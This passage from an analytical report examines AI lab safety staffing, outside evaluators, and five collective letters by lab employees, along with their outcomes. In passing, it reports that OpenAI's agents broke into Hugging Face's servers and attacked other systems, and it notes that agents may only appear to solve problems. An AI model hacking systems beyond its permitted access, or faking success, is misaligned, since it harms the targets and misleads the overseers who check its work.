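The effect on outside evaluation should be easier to see. If OpenAI signs the contracts and the assessors get early access to its models, the prediction that it would pull back will have been wrong. Even with a contract, though, an assessor could find out much less without an insider whose job is to answer its questions. METR had such a person, and Scripps News notes that it published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack in late August.

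Whistleblower law would probably not have settled this dispute. Korbak's warnings inside the company resemble reports that California law protects, but his conversations with METR were part of his job, and METR is not a public authority. A court would also have to decide whether OpenAI's stated reason was the real one.

### Work that continues elsewhere

When a safety researcher leaves, the lab may lose more than the field does. Leike and John Schulman moved to Anthropic, where they could continue safety research with its models and chips. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. A government would struggle to find people with that experience if none ever left the labs.

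Some safety work can only be done at the lab that is developing the model. Only people with access to an unreleased OpenAI model can test that model or object to its release, whereas a published method for making models more honest can be useful at any lab. Suppose two labs have 30 safety researchers each and ten move from one to the other. The field still has 60, but if a disaster is more likely to come from the lab that now has 20, the move may have made things worse, even if the ten do better work than before.

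The remaining staff may also get less done after a reorganisation. The studies of inventors who died found that their colleagues lost skill built up by working with them. OpenAI kept about 25 members of Superalignment but spread them across the company, so it could have lost some of this kind of skill even though they stayed.

Labs can also hire new people. Korbak and Balesni were at the British government's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research when they were lead authors on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, an influential 2025 paper on reading models' reasoning. OpenAI later hired them, so it could still attract experienced safety researchers after the exits of 2024. It then dismissed them, and their successors may ask for firmer promises before joining.

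A leader's influence is harder to replace. OpenAI created a board committee on safety and security in May 2024, and in August it added Zico Kolter, a specialist in AI security at Carnegie Mellon University, to its board. These changes may have improved the board's oversight, but they did not give any research team someone who could argue for its chips every quarter, as Sutskever had.

AI systems now do some alignment research, which could make departures matter less. Frazier and Chandar describe agents adding about three days' work a day for OpenAI's median researcher. If agents added as much to safety research, a team of 16 with enough chips would produce more than 30 people working without agents. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope stronger models will work out how to make their successors safe.

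This makes computing power, and people who can judge the results, more important. A team that gets 1% of a lab's chips can run few agents, however capable they are. Someone also has to check whether the agents have solved a problem or only appear to have, which is harder if their reasoning is unreadable. Losing a few people who can judge this could therefore do more damage than before, even if the team runs more experiments.

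### Measuring what a lab can still do

The table lists the figures and events that outsiders know about for OpenAI and the gaps that prevent a proper comparison over time.

| Part of safety capacity | Known for OpenAI | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 30 long-term safety staff before the exits of 2024; about 16 of them remained in August 2024 | New hires, and any count since |
| Computing power | 20% promised in 2023; Superalignment reportedly received 1% to 2% | Any figure for safety work since the team closed |
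| Leadership | Three heads of safety systems in about two years | How often they won disputes |
| Access to models | Staff test new models for dangerous abilities | How many days they have before a release |
| Outside partners | METR investigated the Hugging Face attack; OpenAI promised contracts with assessors | How much the assessors will be allowed to see |
| Say in decisions | A board committee since 2024; safety teams under a research vice-president since July 2026 | Releases that safety staff delayed or stopped |

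The first two rows come from a critic and from anonymous sources, and neither covers anything after 2024. No similar before-and-after estimate exists for Anthropic, so outsiders cannot tell whether Sharma's resignation affected its safeguards research.

There is no reliable count of any lab's safety papers before and after a wave of departures. Safety research continued at OpenAI after Superalignment closed. In its reply to the three researchers, the company cited its recent papers on monitorability and tests it had released for others to use. But a count of papers would be misleading because a lab controls what its staff may publish. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of powerful AI, and Miles Brundage, another OpenAI researcher who left in 2024, gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons. A fall in the number of papers could mean that the lab was doing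 less safety research or that it was blocking more of it.

Much of the work that protects the public also goes unpublished. A researcher who spends two months testing a model and persuades her managers to fix a dangerous flaw may publish nothing. If she resigns and nobody repeats the tests, the lab's list of papers will not show the loss.

A lab could report what share of its computing power its safety teams used each quarter, how long those teams had access to each model before release, and how many releases they delayed. None of these figures would reveal how to train a model. Safety staff might relabel ordinary work to make the numbers look better, as the vague terms of OpenAI's 20% promise would have allowed. An outside assessor could check the definitions, but only if people inside the lab felt free to answer its questions.

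## Collective letters by lab staff and what followed them

Researchers who stay at a lab can also object together. In Hirschman's terms, a collective letter is a form of voice, and managers can see from it how many of their staff share an objection. Five letters since 2018 are useful to compare because their demands ranged from action on one contract to a change in American policy, and only one included a threat to leave.

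| Letter | Signers and share of staff | Demand | Threat to leave | Management's position | After a month | After a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff on Project Maven, April 2018 | Over 3,000, about 3.5% | Cancel the contract and never build technology for war | None, though several people resigned | Defended the contract at first | Contract still in force | Google let the contract end, and kept a weapons pledge until February 2025 |
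| OpenAI staff, November 2023 | About 730, or 95% | Directors resign and Sam Altman returns | Yes, to Microsoft | Executives signed; the board resisted | Altman back, most directors gone | Altman on the board again since March 2024 |
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | 13, of whom five still worked at a lab; under 1% | Freedom to criticise labs and report risks | None; eight had already left | OpenAI defended its record | No lab had publicly accepted all four demands | A California law protects some whistleblowers; a federal bill is pending |
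| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Nearly 1,000, about 0.5% of Google and OpenAI staff | Refuse certain military uses | None | Both companies negotiated with the Pentagon | OpenAI had signed a contract, then promised to renegotiate parts | Less than a year old; Google signed in April |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134, later over 1,300; about 10% at Anthropic and 3% at OpenAI | US support for tools to pace AI development | None | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours | Little response from Washington | Less than a year old; voluntary accord in September |

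### Project Maven

The Pentagon used Project Maven to analyse drone footage with AI, partly to help choose targets. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end the company's part in it and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. Alphabet then had about 85,000 employees. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google's leaders resisted and several people resigned before the company decided not to renew the contract. Google announced that decision about two months after the letter. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms.

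Google could afford to give way because it earned most of its money from advertising. Its managers only had to think that the dispute would cost more in lost staff and bad publicity than the contract was worth, even if they did not expect thousands of people to resign.

Google removed the pledge from its public website in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Many of the signers had probably left by then. If Google's staff left at the rate SignalFire found for engineers across the industry, only about a third of the signers would have remained.

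Google also made it harder for staff to organise. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She added that layoffs across the industry had weakened employees' position.

### OpenAI's revolt of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. It also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter demanding that the directors bring both men back and resign. The signers said they might otherwise join Microsoft, which had offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Within two days the board agreed to Altman's return, and most of the directors left. Eventually 95% of staff signed, according to Transformer.

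Three motives could explain so many signatures: loyalty to Altman, money from a planned share sale and fear that the company would collapse.

Staff acted as if they were loyal. Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing* relays Brockman's account of people streaming out of the office, cancelling Thanksgiving plans and packing into colleagues' backyards to decide what to do. Brockman was one of the two men they wanted back, so he had reason to remember them as devoted. Some staff may also have been motivated more by anger at the board's silence than by attachment to Altman.

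The share sale gave them a financial reason as well. It valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and nearly 800 employees, roughly the whole workforce, stood to profit, according to TBPN Digest's (2025) summary of Keach Hagey's book about Altman. But OpenAI roughly doubled in size during 2023, so about half of its staff had been there for less than a year. If the company's one-year vesting cliff applied to them, they had no vested shares, and the chance to sell immediately cannot explain most of their signatures. Even if everyone who refused to sign was a recent recruit, about nine in ten recent recruits signed.

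Those recruits still had reason to fear a collapse, which would have made their unvested shares worthless and ended work they believed in. Their signatures therefore do not show which loss mattered more to them. Some people may have signed only because they did not want to be among the few whose names were missing.

Transformer reported that Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Cullen O'Keefe, who all worked on safety or policy, did not seem to have signed the letter. Leike still called on the board to resign, so he could object to the directors' conduct without asking for Altman's return. Four people are too few to prove much, but their apparent absence from the letter suggests that views about safety affected who signed.

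The letter also shows that equity may not weaken a threat to resign when staff act together. Suppose a researcher's shares are worth $4 million if OpenAI survives and nothing if most of her colleagues go to Microsoft. If she resigns alone, she loses $4 million. If she expects most of her colleagues to resign, her shares will be worthless even if she stays, so she loses nothing by going with them, and Microsoft will pay her salary. Each new signature therefore made the group's threat more believable.

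The directors kept their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but using it would have left them with almost no staff. They had also shown employees little evidence for their decision. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a director who voted for the dismissal and then signed the letter, had listed 20 occasions when he believed Altman had misled executives. Another director, Helen Toner, said months later that the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). If the board had given such examples on the Friday, fewer people might have signed.

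Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after an investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give investigators information. Directors at other labs now have reason to think they can remove a popular chief executive only if staff trust the board more than the executive. A collective letter can therefore weaken oversight of a lab as well as strengthen it.

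Hetzner (2023) reported in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* that commentators expected people to leave even though Altman had returned. Many of OpenAI's long-term safety staff left over the next nine months. The revolt may have persuaded some of them that nobody could restrain Altman, though they had other reasons too.

### "A Right to Warn"

Thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names, according to TIME. They argued that staff were among the few people who could hold the labs accountable, because governments did not yet regulate many of the risks.

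The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies for four commitments. The first was not to ban criticism about risks or punish it by taking away vested pay. The second was to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. The third was to support open criticism as long as trade secrets are protected, and the fourth was not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

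The fourth demand would have required the most change from a lab, since managers would have to let an employee judge when the other channels had failed. The first would have required little from OpenAI, because it had released most former staff from its ban on criticism 12 days earlier. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI had also announced a new safety committee a week before the letter. The letter cannot have caused either change, but publicity about departing staff probably contributed to both.

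Only five of the signers still worked at a lab, and four of those five were anonymous. OpenAI's managers could not tell which of their employees had signed or which might resign. The signers also published little evidence that might have alarmed outsiders. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for accusing the company of recklessness but offering few details. Confidentiality agreements, which the signers wanted changed, explain part of the lack of detail.

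Legislators later included some of the same ideas in California's SB 53 and Senator Grassley's pending whistleblower bill. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Neither measure gives staff the general right to go public proposed in the letter.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to permit domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Staff at Google and OpenAI then urged their leaders to do the same.

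The signers thought the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* quotes their explanation that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". If Google and OpenAI both refused, the Pentagon might have to accept limits, but if only one refused, it would lose the business and protect nobody. A joint letter could show each company that the other's staff opposed the deal, but not what the other's chief executive would do. The plan also depended on companies whose staff had not signed, such as Elon Musk's xAI, which also accepted the Pentagon's terms.

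The open letter initially had just over 200 signers, most of them from Google. The total soon passed 450, about half of whom gave their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put it at almost a thousand. That was about 0.5% of the staff of Google and OpenAI, since Alphabet alone had nearly 200,000 employees, but the share among people who work on AI must have been higher. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to Jeff Dean, then the company's chief scientist, to ask for the same limits.

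OpenAI signed a contract anyway. Some of its staff protested, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Because staff and customers pressed OpenAI at the same time, this promise cannot be credited to the letter alone. Staff from both companies also filed a court brief, in a personal capacity, to support Anthropic against the government, as Fortune (2026) reported.

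Google held out longer. On 27 April more than 580 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, and the company confirmed a deal the next day, according to The Next Web. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a clause that gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. Under the contract, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but lawyers told Nolan that the Pentagon is not obliged to comply. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called it "shameful".

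Refusing the Pentagon was riskier for Google in 2026 than in 2018. The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products, so Google could expect similar treatment if it refused. Google's rivals had also accepted the terms, which made it easier for Google to defend doing the same.

Yet in February Google had withdrawn from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. This may mean staff and managers still agreed on a limit when a project was explicitly a weapon. The review could equally have given Google a respectable reason to drop a project it did not want.

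### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They worried that AI systems might soon do most AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control.

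The signers included lab leaders such as Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement the same day.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the launch-day list on the code-sharing site GitHub, counted 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Using headcounts from LinkedIn, a researcher quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. DeepMind's true share was probably lower, because the list includes Google staff from other divisions.

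About 24% of signers were anonymous, compared with roughly half of the military letter's signers at the time of Engadget's count. People have less reason to hide their names when their chief executive has also signed, and their signatures are then weaker evidence of courage or of disagreement with management.

Many signers had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought trying to pace development could do more harm than good, but preferred a careful plan to a sudden reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive. Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, called his support conflicted because he distrusted how governments might use such powerful technology. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate power in a few hands. Others, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, wanted a coordinated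 slowdown. The request was narrow enough for all of them to sign, so the number of signatures does not show how many people want AI development to slow.

Outsiders criticized the statement for different reasons. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports objections that China would not wait and that established labs wanted rules to keep out smaller competitors. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that it was the signers' own company and "they could just stop". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the wording far too soft.

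Sinofsky's objection applies better to the chief executives than to most of their staff. Even the executives are not hypocrites for signing and continuing to build if they believe that a lab that stopped alone would only lose its place to a less careful rival. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. But a sincere executive can still find a letter convenient. This one contained no demands on the labs themselves, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The quick endorsements are therefore weak evidence that staff can make their employers act against their own interests.

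By mid-September the list had passed 1,300 names, but the federal government had made almost no substantive response, Sanger and Volz wrote in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. President Trump said he had no concerns about human extinction and worried more about losing to China. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the state legislators who wrote three laws on frontier AI called on the labs to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves.

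On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must improve its models more slowly. He also proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside the labs. Altman agreed and promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Later that month six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, agreeing to work with independent auditors and to stop their models from hacking other systems. The accord covers how each company tests and controls its own models, whereas the letter requested an international effort.

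The letter may have encouraged these steps, but it was one of several events that summer. Jacob Coxon, who had signed it, publicly resigned from Anthropic four days before Amodei's essay. Amodei cited the recent attacks by OpenAI's models.

### Scarce signers, believable exits and grantable demands

A letter should have most force when the signers are hard to replace, when managers believe that they might leave, and when the employer can grant the demand. The first two conditions can be put into numbers. Let n be the number of signers, p the chance that each of them leaves over a refusal, and c the cost of losing one. Managers who care only about cost should give way if

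n × p × c > g

where g is the cost of granting the demand.

A letter signed by a few researchers who are hard to replace can put more pressure on managers than one signed by thousands of engineers. Suppose 3,000 engineers sign a letter, and managers think 2% of them will leave if its demands are refused. If each costs $500,000 to replace, the expected cost of refusing is $30 million. If only 20 leading researchers sign, but each has a 10% chance of leaving and would cost $20 million to replace, the expected cost is $40 million.

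Three conditions helped the OpenAI staff letter succeed within days: almost everyone who could train the company's models had signed it, Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to leave believable, and the board could reinstate Sam Altman as CEO immediately.

Google also gave in to employees over Maven, although the signers included no large group of scarce researchers and made no collective threat to leave. The inequality can explain this only if the contract was worth little to Google or the bad publicity did it serious harm. In 2026 Google had more to lose by refusing the Pentagon, and managers had less reason to fear resignations. Some of the signers were scarce AI researchers who could easily have moved to Anthropic, the one leading lab that had refused the Pentagon's terms. But they did not say they would, and about half of the signers on the joint letter were anonymous when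 Engadget counted. Anonymity protects employees from retaliation but makes it harder for managers to see whom they might lose.

"A Right to Warn" had 13 signers, who had even less leverage because most had already resigned. A lab could have met their four demands on its own, so their failure to win all four fits the idea that a credible threat to quit matters. "Pacing the Frontier" had the hardest signers to replace of any letter except perhaps OpenAI's, but it called for an international system, which no lab can create by itself. An employer can endorse such a demand without giving anything up, and leave it unmet.

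This is a weak test, because only one letter met all three conditions. It is also easier to judge how believable a threat was once the result is known. If managers refused a letter from a lab's best researchers, with a real threat to leave over something the lab could easily change, that would count against the idea, but none of the five letters is such a case. The five also leave out letters that reporters never heard about, perhaps because managers quietly agreed to them.

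### Influence without an open letter

Researchers can press for changes every day in meetings and internal messages, or by criticising company policy in public. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that staff believe they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

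The labs' own pay policies strengthen this kind of pressure. Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among the perks that top researchers enjoy. OpenAI, for example, dropped its vesting cliff, so new recruits can object with less risk to their pay.

OpenAI's spokesperson instead attributed its policies to the speed at which its technology was advancing. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had also adapted to a public backlash and to safety incidents. Once they expected some regulation, they had commercial reasons to help write it. All of these pressures favored the same change in 2026, so the order of events cannot show which one caused it. The effect of staff pressure would be easier to identify if a lab's researchers and its commercial interests conflicted, as they did over OpenAI's Pentagon contract, which the company promised to renegotiate but did not cancel.

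The clearest case of staff influence concerns political donations by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, and had pledged another $25 million. Some OpenAI researchers openly criticised the group. In late September 2026, news broke that Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give more. He wrote that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here", according to Common Dreams' *Stand With the People*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, drew on internal Slack messages and credited employees with the decision.

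Brockman's message is better evidence than timing alone, because he gives the reason in it. But he was writing to the staff who had complained, so he had an incentive to tell them they had been heard. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, instead credited progressives' campaign against the group. Both explanations could be right, since researchers may have minded the donation more once it became politically embarrassing.

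This demand was also easier for Brockman to grant than most, because it saved him $25 million and cost OpenAI nothing. The next day OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers. Leading the Future kept the Brockmans' first $25 million and had another $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. In October it was spending on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).
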